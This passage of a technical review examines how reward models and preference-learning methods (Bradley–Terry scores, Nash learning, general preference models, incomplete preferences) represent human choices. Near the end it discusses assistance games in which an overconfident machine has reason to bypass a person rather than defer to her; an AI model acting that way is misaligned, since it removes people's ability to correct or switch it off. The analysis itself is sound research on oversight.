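Comparisons can also hide how a population is divided. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if half ranked the replies B, A, C and half C, A, B. Nobody ranks B last in the first population, which makes it a compromise, while the compromise in the second is A. Developers can't tell the two populations apart from anonymous pairwise comparisons, but they could with a full ranking from each person. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that developers need rankings of at least three replies to identify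 the different types of rater.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who made the comparison. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to university. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it. As an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit from the other content and 20 per cent gain 20 units from learning about the grant. The average gain is 0.8 units from the other content and 4 from the grant, but users prefer the other content in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. Using these averages assumes that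 gains can be compared between people, which comparisons of replies do not establish.

Disagreement is common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. Annotators preferred different replies in about 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most disagreements reflected taste or an ambiguous request, not an annotator's error. For example, two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answered in 356 words and the other in 53, and people disagreed about which answer was better.

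Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict average helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two replies was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to agreement than to a tie. Combining the annotators' judgements before training explains part of this, because it discards the disagreement. But the researchers found similar behaviour in models trained on every annotator's judgement.

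Both groups propose learning a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A reply that half of users love and half dislike then has a wider distribution than one that everyone finds acceptable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these models were better at telling disagreement from agreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on data that mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. Their model detected where the two aims conflicted. Choosing cautiously when scores were uncertain also sharply reduced how often the model favoured harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training.

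A separate distribution for each trip could show that people disagree about Australia, but not that the people who like x also like x+, and like it slightly more. Gert's intervals left out the same information.

### Three readings of one choice

A single choice can be as ambiguous as a rate. Suppose a traveller books Lisbon instead of Barcelona. Wang gives three possible explanations. The traveller may prefer Lisbon. She may find the cities impossible to rank and pick Lisbon arbitrarily. Or she may find the choice hard at first, then come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. The training record is the same in each case, with Lisbon marked as chosen and Barcelona as rejected.

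Which explanation is correct affects what the system should do next. If she has always preferred Lisbon, it makes sense to recommend it again. If she picked arbitrarily, a good offer on Barcelona would suit her just as well. If she formed the preference by deliberating, the system can rely on it now but shouldn't conclude that she always had it. Her reasons, such as wanting to be near the sea that summer, may not apply to her next trip.

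A model's uncertainty doesn't show which explanation is right either. Wang points out that if a model predicts a 50 per cent chance of each city, the traveller may be indifferent, the cities may be incommensurable, or the model may lack information about her. Repeated choices could help to some extent, as they do with a divided population, but someone who first picked Lisbon arbitrarily may return because she now knows the restaurants. Developers could instead let people report that they cannot rank two options, though people would have to be able to distinguish this from indifference.

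### Do comparisons carry too little quantity?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They argue that comparisons contain too little information about how much better one reply is than another, and that reward models need more quantitative data.

An algorithm that sees only which reply a developer prefers for each prompt can't always find the language model she would like most. Suppose one language model gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Two developers agree on the better reply to every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same language model for both, and one of them will get the model she likes less.

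The proof covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles can reveal the sizes of differences in value. For example, a developer could reveal that she cares more about medicine than poetry by preferring an even chance of better medical advice to an even chance of a better poem. Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest such choices as a future source of data.

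Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons to doubt that strength of preference can be recovered from choice rates, which is how the Bradley–Terry model infers it. First, almost everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the rates are nearly the same, the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Second, most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of replies, so nobody can observe how often people would choose each one.

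The researchers asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected over 25,000 answers. They divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, to correct for people who habitually name larger sums. They then trained a version of DPO to match the amounts instead of only predicting the winner. The annotators reported that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer.

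In the first experiment, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. The version trained on prices agreed with their choice in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO agreed in 83 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the version trained on prices matched the annotators' choice in 92 per cent of those. This is the best evidence for the method, because the annotators judged whole models directly.

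The results for chatbots trained on the real price data were more mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the price named | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred reply where the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours the preferred reply where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
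| Wins on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices shifted effort from style to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended, but it hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred reply. The gain on the price-weighted measure is unsurprising, since the method was trained to match the quantity used to calculate it. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, both versions lost the great majority of comparisons.

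Prices have their own problems as a measure of value. The annotators only said what they would pay. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much money she has. Dividing by the standard deviation makes annotators' answers easier to combine, but removes any real difference in how much they care about the replies overall.

The method also assumes that the developer's preferences between language models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness, so asking for prices does not fill gaps in preferences. Suppose the traveller would pay 100 dollars to move from x to x+, but nothing to move between y and either Australian trip. The scores that best match these prices put x+ about 33 dollars above y, and x about 33 dollars below it, so they again imply a preference for South Africa over plain Australia. Whitfill and Slocum are right that comparisons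 within prompts leave out how much each improvement matters, but those comparisons also leave out whether two options can be ranked at all, which prices do not supply.

### The score as a local approximation

Developers can reply that a reward model is a tool for improving a chatbot and need not be a theory of value. On this view, a score summarises how people choose among replies to a certain kind of request, and it only has to be accurate enough to produce better replies. Developers who take this view give up the quantity claim but keep a weak form of the representation claim.

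Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to improve a language model mainly needs to put replies in the right order. The Bradley–Terry model does this under suitable conditions, but an ordinary classifier that learns to predict which replies win can do it too. If a system writes ten replies and sends the user the one with the highest score, only the order matters. The sizes of the scores matter more in RLHF, because training weighs them against the policy's penalty and trades improvements on one prompt against losses on another.

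Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise scalar rewards in general but accept them in narrow settings without sharp practical or moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving mathematics homework. In these settings, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. The comparisons behind most reward models are also narrow, because annotators judge how well a reply follows an instruction rather than how good it is for the user's life as a whole. Scores learned from such judgements can guide a limited system, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the scores will generalise to other settings.

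The four trips show that a single score may suit some travel choices but not others. A person choosing a flight to Sydney can probably trade price against time, so one score per flight may be enough. The same person may have no settled way to compare Australia with South Africa, in which case one score per holiday could misrepresent her.

A defender can go further and claim that ranking options she leaves unranked is often harmless. The fitted scores put y above x, but if she has no preference between them, she has no complaint when the system books y. The scores also match her one preference among the three trips, which is for x+ over x. For a single choice with nothing else at stake, any ranking that agrees with all her preferences is adequate.

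An invented preference stops being harmless when the system gives something up to act on it. Suppose the system has booked x and could exchange it for y for a fee. She would not pay, because she does not prefer y. But y scores about half a point higher, so a system that maximised the scores would pay any fee that lowered the score by less than that. The system could also mislead her by reporting that she prefers South Africa, or steer thousands of people with similar records to the same country.

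Another risk is that developers will use the approximation more widely than the defence allows. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for treating people's preferences as the same for everyone and fixed over time. A reward model for grocery orders may work despite these simplifications, but one for a general assistant is much less likely to, because the assistant advises different people about careers, illness and family over many years.

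Developers can test whether the approximation holds in a particular setting by collecting repeated judgements on sets of three options, multiplying the odds for two of the pairs, and comparing the result with the odds for the third. For the three trips, the Bradley–Terry model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for x+ against y, but the observed odds are about 1.2 to 1. When the mismatch is this large, or when people's choices form a cycle, a model that predicts each comparison directly from the pair may fit better than any set of scores.

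## Can a model learn comparisons without scoring each option?

A general preference model takes both options as input and estimates the chance that people choose the first. In the simplest design, developers put a prompt and two replies into one text and train a language model to predict which reply people prefer. Because the model doesn't have to place the options on a scale, it can learn all three rates in the three-trips example (90 per cent for x+ over x, 55 per cent for x+ over y and 50 per cent for x over y), which no set of Bradley–Terry scores could match.

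The fitted scores also depended on which other trips the developers included. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out that a model of pairs avoids this problem if it has enough data, because the rate for one pair is the same whatever else is in the dataset.

The simple design is slow, since comparing every pair among ten replies takes 45 predictions. Its prediction can also change when the two replies swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that processes each reply only once and isn't affected by their order.

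### Replies as arrows

Zhang and colleagues' model gives each reply a short list of numbers, and a formula combines two lists into a prediction. In the smallest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂). The strength of the preference for A is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the chance that people choose A is σ(s(A, B)), with the same function σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities for a pair therefore always sum to one, and a reply compared with itself gets 50 per cent. If every reply's second number is 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

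Cycles become possible when both numbers vary. If each reply is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, s(A, B) is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. A reply is therefore more likely than not to beat any other that is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If A, B and C point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 70 per cent.

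Two numbers per option are also enough for the three trips. Let x be (1, 0), y be (0.09, 0) and x+ be (0, −2.2). The formula gives s(x+, x) = 2.2, s(x+, y) = 0.2 and s(x, y) = 0, which correspond to 90, 55 and 50 per cent. An option's two numbers don't measure how good it is. The arrows for x and y point the same way, and x's is longer only because people choose x+ over x more often than they choose x+ over y.

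Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of this kind can represent any table of preference strengths among finitely many replies, if the lists are long enough. For an even number of replies, the proof uses lists whose length equals the number of replies. Their experiments used lists of two to eight numbers, so a practical model cannot represent every pattern.

### Splitting a ranking from a cycle

A model that gives each answer two numbers cannot represent a cycle with a clear winner above it. For example, three wrong answers might form a cycle because people disagree about their style, while a correct answer beats all three. If each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, the correct answer's arrow beats only arrows in the half-turn ahead of it, and three arrows that fit inside a half-turn cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that longer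 lists of numbers can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members.

Their solution is to add an ordinary score r to each reply:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c is a cyclic part computed from arrows as before. A theorem from game theory guarantees that any preference strengths can be split this way. For a finite list, the score of an option is its average strength against every option, including itself, and the cyclic part is the remainder. If the correct answer beats each wrong one by 2, and the wrong answers beat one another in a cycle by 0.7, the correct answer scores 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The scores account for all the correct answer's wins, and the remainder is the cycle.

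The name "cyclic part" can mislead, as the three trips show. Their scores are 0.80 for x+, −0.07 for y and −0.73 for x. The cyclic part is whatever the scores don't explain. Here it favours x+ over x, x over y, and y over x+, each by 0.67, even though people's choices contain no cycle. The scores also rank South Africa above plain Australia, a preference that nobody has. The cyclic part cancels this difference exactly, but a developer who ranked the trips by score alone would reintroduce it.

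A trained model separates the ranking from the cyclic part less exactly than the theorem does. The theorem requires the arrows in the cyclic part to average zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one model. They accept that the cyclic part may contain some of the ranking.

### A game between two policies

A model that predicts comparisons can't identify a best reply for a chatbot to learn if the replies form a cycle, because each one loses to another. Munos and colleagues define a training goal that exists even then. Developers first train a preference model to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one reply to another. They then treat training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its reply. The two payoffs always add up to one, so John von Neumann's minimax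 theorem of 1928 guarantees that there is a policy no rival beats more than half the time. That policy is the training goal. If both players use it, neither can do better by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three people rank three replies:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

As with the painting, the poem and the song, the majorities form a cycle: two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every reply wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 per cent split for every pair. RLHF with equal scores doesn't change the policy, so if the chatbot started out giving reply A 80 per cent of the time, it would continue to do so.

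For the equilibrium, let a policy use A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against this policy, the three replies win at these rates:

- A wins 1/2 + (b − c)/6.
- B wins 1/2 + (c − a)/6.
- C wins 1/2 + (a − b)/6.

An unbeatable policy must keep all three rates at or below one half. This requires b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so the probabilities must be equal. The equilibrium policy gives each reply a third of the time.

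Each person's own preferences are transitive, so the equilibrium is a way to choose replies for a group whose members disagree, and it does not describe any one person's attitudes. It gives each person her favourite reply only a third of the time, whereas a system that could identify who was asking could give it to her every time.

The equilibrium changes smoothly when the groups are slightly unequal. Suppose 34 per cent of a population share Ann's ranking, 33 per cent Ben's and 33 per cent Cat's. A then has a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than B or C, so a policy that maximised the score would always answer A. The equilibrium policy answers A 34 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and C 34 per cent. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than RLHF does.

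### The role of regularisation

As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model, a practice called regularisation. Munos and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the preference model is more accurate for replies like those it was trained on, and that developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The penalty applies to both players in the game, which then has exactly one equilibrium.

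Write τ for the size of the penalty and π_ref for the first-stage model. At the equilibrium, the policy π gives each reply A the probability

π(A) = π_ref(A) exp(P(A over π)/τ) / Z,

where P(A over π) is the chance that people prefer A to a reply drawn from π itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with what game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. The formula matches the one for RLHF, except that a win rate against the policy's own replies replaces the reward model's score. Training still uses one number for each reply, but the number changes as the policy changes, so it cannot be a fixed measure of how good the reply is.

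Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. Each round, it blends the current policy with the first-stage model to form an opponent, then raises the probability of replies that tend to beat that opponent. Simpler methods can circle around the equilibrium without settling, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever would have won the last round. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, so developers don't need to store and average earlier policies, which would take a lot of memory.

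### When the equilibrium collapses

Economists and political theorists studied the unregularised equilibrium long before chatbots existed. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies it with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If one reply beats each of the others in a majority vote, the rule always picks that reply. So if 51 per cent of people prefer A to B and there are no other replies, Nash learning always picks A, and so does RLHF. The three-person case produces a mixture because the majority preferences form a cycle, not because the method generally gives minorities a share.

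A penalty prevents this collapse, but it preserves the first-stage model's habits. With τ at 0.1 and a first-stage model that uses A and B equally, the 51 per cent majority for A raises the policy's use of A only to 52.5 per cent. If the first-stage model used A 90 per cent of the time, the equilibrium policy would use it about 91 per cent, even though people are almost evenly divided.

Maximal lotteries can also give an option less probability after it gains support, as Kim and colleagues note. Suppose reply A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60 per cent majority, so the equilibrium uses each reply a third of the time. Some people then change their minds and rank A above B, which raises that majority to 70 per cent. The new equilibrium uses A and B 25 per cent of the time each, and C 50 per cent. A loses a quarter of its share because B, the only reply that beats C, has become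 weaker.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a chatbot that offers several replies and lets the user pick. A Nash policy that has collapsed to the majority's favourite gains almost nothing from offering more replies, because it repeats the same one. They prove that a game with more players yields a policy that offers k replies and does better. Against any rival that offers a single reply, the user prefers one of the k replies at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This guarantee, the highest any method can give in general, is two thirds for two replies and 90 per cent for nine.

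### A chain of improvements

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider Nash learning too pessimistic for training a chatbot because it optimizes against the worst opponent. They instead start with one reply and repeatedly replace it with another, chosen at random with a bias towards replies that people prefer to the current one. The chance of moving from x to y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y)), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving reply y and U(x, y) measures the preference for y over x. The aligned policy gives each reply a probability equal to its long-run frequency in this process.

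Suppose U is the log-odds and the first-stage model gives A, B and C equal probability. In the three-person cycle, a chain at A moves to C with probability 4/7, stays at A with probability 2/7 and moves to B with probability 1/7. By symmetry, it visits all three equally often in the long run, which matches the Nash equilibrium.

If scores explain every comparison, the Markov chain's next reply doesn't depend on its current one, so the chain reaches the RLHF policy in one step. Koriyama and Liang prove that when scores explain almost everything, the Markov chain and Nash learning make nearly the same correction to RLHF, and two steps of the chain capture most of that correction. The choice between the two methods matters more when scores fit badly, which is also when there is most reason to abandon scores.

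### How common are cycles?

The case for these methods rests partly on cyclic preferences, but there is little evidence of how often they occur. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites a 1954 study for the claim that human preferences are not always transitive, and several other papers cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work. Both predate chatbots, so they cannot show how often people's judgements of chatbot replies form cycles. Munos and colleagues treat whether individuals have cyclic preferences as a long-standing question.

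Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates replies on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly in four such datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50 and 63 per cent right. Any ranking of three replies in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right, so no set of scores could do better than about 67 per cent. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often raters produce them.

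Munos and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries written by 14 policies, and its preferences among three of them formed a cycle. It preferred a policy averaged over training to the RLHF policy 51.0 per cent of the time, the RLHF policy to a policy trained against itself 51.1 per cent, and that policy to the averaged one 51.2 per cent. Each figure is only about one point above 50 per cent, so the cycle could easily be noise.

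Developers could check whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from inconsistent individuals. Someone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in a population of such people the three agreement rates add up to at most 200 per cent. The three-person example reaches this limit. If each rate were 80 per cent, the total would be 240 per cent, so some individuals must have chosen inconsistently.

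### Gains over reward models

Both new designs have beaten reward models on tests of which reply is better, though often by little. In the table, each general model has the list length that scored best for it:

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | With a separate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
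| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained on about 80,000 comparisons, and the last two from Huang and colleagues. The largest gain, on the smaller model, is substantial. But each RewardBench question pairs a better reply with a worse one, so the test contains no cycles to predict, and the gain may have come just from the extra numbers making the model easier to fit. On the harder RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four replies, the general model's advantage almost disappeared.

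Huang and colleagues emphasise their results on questions with several equally correct answers, where their model scored 74.51 per cent and the best rival 73.53. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference a single question. Their better evidence is that their model learned faster than the general model, and ended up more accurate, on artificial data that contained both a cycle and a clear winner.

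Training chatbots with these models has given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with a set of reference answers. After the last round of training, chatbots trained with the general model had win rates 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores. Their answers were also up to 65 per cent longer, and automated judges tend to favour longer answers. When the benchmark corrected for length, their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower in all four comparisons.

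Huang and colleagues report a clearer gain on Arena-Hard. With Gemma as the preference model, their full method won 46.8 per cent of comparisons, against 40.9 for Bradley–Terry scores and 42.1 for the general model. The full method also changes the training procedure, relying more on scores at first and more on the cyclic part later, so the cyclic part doesn't explain the whole difference.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning by training policies to summarise online posts. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the best of six Nash-MD versions beat RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons, and the worst in 28.4 per cent. The versions differed only in how much of the first-stage model they blended into the opponent. Munos and colleagues say the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't establish that it is superior. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts Nash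 learning to image generators, using people's choices between pairs of pictures, and reports improvements over earlier methods.

### A verdict for every pair

These methods allow cycles and don't need fixed scores, but they still assume that the chances of choosing A over B and B over A sum to one. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer A, 40 per cent prefer B, and 20 per cent say they cannot rank them. To use these methods, a developer has to discard the last group or divide it evenly between A and B. Either way, the model learns a rate of 50 per cent, the same rate it would learn if everyone were indifferent.

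A general model preserves some evidence that Bradley–Terry scores lose. It can reproduce all three rates for the trips, so a developer who knows which improvement to try can apply the small-improvement test to its predictions.

Nash learning does not use this evidence. In the game, A gets one half against B whether people are indifferent, evenly divided or unable to rank the two.

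## Can a model learn that two options are unranked?

A model can learn that a person leaves two trips unranked only if her answers show it. Most training data come from people who had to pick one option. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone declines to choose, developers commonly discard the comparison.

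### What people do when they may decline

Drago and colleagues cite three experimental papers on what happens when people can put off a choice. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people defer more often when the options conflict, for instance because one is cheaper and the other is better. Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when the options are similarly attractive. In 2022 Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. Those who could defer made more consistent choices, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

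A person who defers a choice may still have a preference. A shopper may wait because she wants to read reviews or finds deciding unpleasant. Dhar's result also suggests that some people defer when they are close to indifferent.

The finding about consistency is better evidence. Suppose a traveller always takes Australia with the bonus (x+) over Australia without it (x), but cannot rank either against South Africa (y). If she has to choose and picks arbitrarily, she will choose x over y half the time and y over x+ half the time. She will do both in a quarter of the rounds of questions, and her choices in those rounds will form a cycle. If she can decline to choose, the cycles disappear. But someone with complete preferences who makes mistakes on close comparisons would also become more consistent by skipping them, so greater consistency alone doesn't show that the options are unranked. These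 experiments also concern people's own choices, and annotators who compare chatbot replies might decline more or less often.

### Learning a set of rewards

The traveller can be represented by a set of rewards and a unanimity rule, which ranks one trip above another only if the first is better under every reward in the set. Suppose each trip has two features, the quality of its beaches and the quality of its wildlife. Australia scores (6, 4), South Africa scores (4, 6), and the bonus adds 0.2 to each feature. Each reward is a weighted sum of the features, but no single weighting is correct for the traveller. A weight of either 0.4 or 0.6 on beaches is permissible, with the rest on wildlife.

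| Trip | Features | Beaches weighted 0.4 | Beaches weighted 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x+ (Australia with the bonus) | (6.2, 4.2) | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| x (Australia) | (6, 4) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| y+ (South Africa with the bonus) | (4.2, 6.2) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| y (South Africa) | (4, 6) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Under both weights, x+ scores higher than x, and y+ scores higher than y. Every pair of trips to different countries is ranked differently under the two weights, so requiring unanimity reproduces all six of her attitudes. If a developer averages the two weights to get a single reward, x+ scores 5.2 and y scores 5.0, while x and y tie, so the gaps in her ranking disappear again.

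The set also covers trips she has never considered. If Peru offers (7, 3.5), it scores 4.9 and 5.6. Both scores are higher than plain Australia's, so the model predicts that she prefers Peru to x. It also predicts that she will leave Peru unranked against each of the other three trips.

A developer could estimate the weights by varying the size of the bonus. If beaches have a weight of w, Australia with a bonus of b on each feature beats plain South Africa when b is greater than 2 − 4w. This threshold is 0.4 when w is 0.4, so if the traveller begins to prefer the Australian trip when the bonus passes 0.4, her lowest permissible weight on beaches is 0.4. Improving the South African trip instead gives her highest permissible weight. The small-improvement test can therefore measure how wide the gap in her preferences is, assuming that the developer has identified the right features and that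 their values can be added together.

Wang argues that a model cannot identify unranked pairs just by comparing the options' raw features. Engineers with several objectives often make such comparisons to find the Pareto front, the options that no other option dominates. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the front, since only one of them provides cake, yet nobody finds that choice hard. He also describes a simulation of hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, which compared them on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. The dominated rules were eliminated, and policymakers were left to choose among the rest. Being on the front doesn't show whether policymakers would prefer one of the remaining rules, find them equally good or be unable to rank them.

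Pareto dominance is also a unanimity rule, but over every weight from 0 to 1. The traveller's permissible weights cover a much narrower range. A trip offering (10, 3.9) doesn't dominate plain Australia, because its wildlife is slightly worse, but it wins easily at both 0.4 and 0.6.

### Four answers instead of two

Drago and colleagues extend reinforcement learning from comparisons by letting a person give one of four answers: she prefers the first option, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds the two incomparable. They use "incomparable" for any conflict between objectives that prevents a ranking, so it matches "unranked" here, not Rabinowicz's narrower term.

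Their model gives each option several utilities. With two, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which the first option leads on each. The four answers then get these scores:

- prefers the first: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- prefers the second: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- indifferent: α
- unranked: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers α and β represent the person's general readiness to report indifference or a gap, and γ her sensitivity to conflict. With one utility and only the first two answers, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

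To see how the model works, give Australia utilities of (8, 2) and South Africa (2, 8), and let the bonus add 2 to each. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the predictions are:

| Pair | Prefers the first | Prefers the second | Indifferent | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and an identical trip | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| x+ and x | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| x and y | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| x+ and y | 9% | 0% | 3% | 87% |

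The most likely answer is right for every pair, and the results for the remaining trips follow by symmetry. The bonus barely reduces the chance that she leaves the two countries unranked. A threshold for ties could not do this for all four trips.

Allowing "unranked" as an answer makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. In the example, if the person has called x and y unranked, the loss is 0.07 when x leads by 6 on the first utility and trails by 6 on the second, or the reverse. Halfway between, where x and y tie on both utilities, the loss is 1.74. An algorithm that only moves downhill can therefore settle on a poor fit.

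If training finds the best fit, the predicted answer rates approach the person's true rates as she makes more comparisons. If it finds only a local optimum, the guaranteed limit on the error includes an extra term that grows with how often she reports a gap, and more data won't remove that term. A known procedure finds the best fit for two objectives, but finding an efficient procedure for three remains an open problem.

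A model that fits the answers perfectly may still not reveal what the objectives are. The four answers determine the sum of an option's utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which is which and how large the differences between them are. For example, doubling the conflict between the utilities and halving γ would leave every prediction unchanged. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities give the same answers. The model can then learn that a traveller cannot rank Australia against South Africa and still not learn whether beaches, wildlife or something else is responsible.

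More objectives cause another problem, because the score for "unranked" depends on how unequal the leads are, even when they all favour the same option. With four objectives, if an option is far better on one and slightly better on the other three, the model can give "unranked" the highest probability. There must be only two or three objectives for the model to meet all its basic requirements and still guarantee that a clear preference is more probable than "unranked" when one option is better on every objective.

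Drago and colleagues tested the model on a simulated expert who moved around a grid of 25 squares and answered 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a corner and reaching the top row, the model recovered the pattern of both rewards. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, as the theory predicts. Because the simulated expert generated its answers from the same model that the algorithm was fitting, the test illustrates the mathematics but gives no evidence that people's answers follow the formula.

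### An assistant with several utilities

Benavoli and colleagues also learn several utilities, but from choices in which a person may keep more than one option. In their simulation, every option is a number from 1 to 9 and the person has two hidden utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8, which is better on both utilities. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is better on one utility. After 100 choices, the algorithm recovered two utility functions that explain her behaviour. It cannot recover their exact shapes, since stretching either function without changing how it orders the options would lead to the same choices.

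They are particularly concerned with what happens when people cannot keep both. Suppose the traveller settles on a weight for beaches each time she is forced to choose, and the weights vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks x over y half the time and x+ over y about 69 per cent of the time, but she always picks x+ over x. On average, x+ leads both y and x by the same 0.2. An observer who assumes that she has one utility would conclude that she makes many mistakes when comparing countries and none when comparing bonuses. In fact she has made no mistakes, because she had no ranking of the countries when she was forced to choose.

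This matters in an assistance game, where a machine can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then accepts the plan or switches the machine off. If she makes no mistakes and the machine is uncertain what she wants, deferring is always optimal. If she makes mistakes and the machine is certain of her utility, deferring is never optimal, because her errors could only make the result worse. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced choices are dangerous because they make a perfectly rational person look error-prone, which gives an overconfident machine a reason to bypass her.

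Their remedy is to let the person report gaps in her preferences and to give the machine a list of payoffs for each action, one for each of her utilities. One action then beats another only by dominating it. They prove that if the person is rational, no action dominates deferring to her, whether or not the machine is uncertain.

This guarantee is weaker than the original one. Suppose the traveller has booked South Africa and the machine is considering a switch to Australia. Using the two weights as her utilities, the current booking gives her (5.2, 4.8) and the switch gives her (4.8, 5.2). If the machine defers, she keeps her booking, because Australia is not better on both. But neither deferring nor switching her trip without asking is dominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the machine remains undecided and takes no action. Taking no action protects her, but it has to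 come from a further rule about how to act on unranked options. The theorem also doesn't help if she makes mistakes and the machine is certain of her utilities, because deferring is then always dominated.

### A jury of reward models

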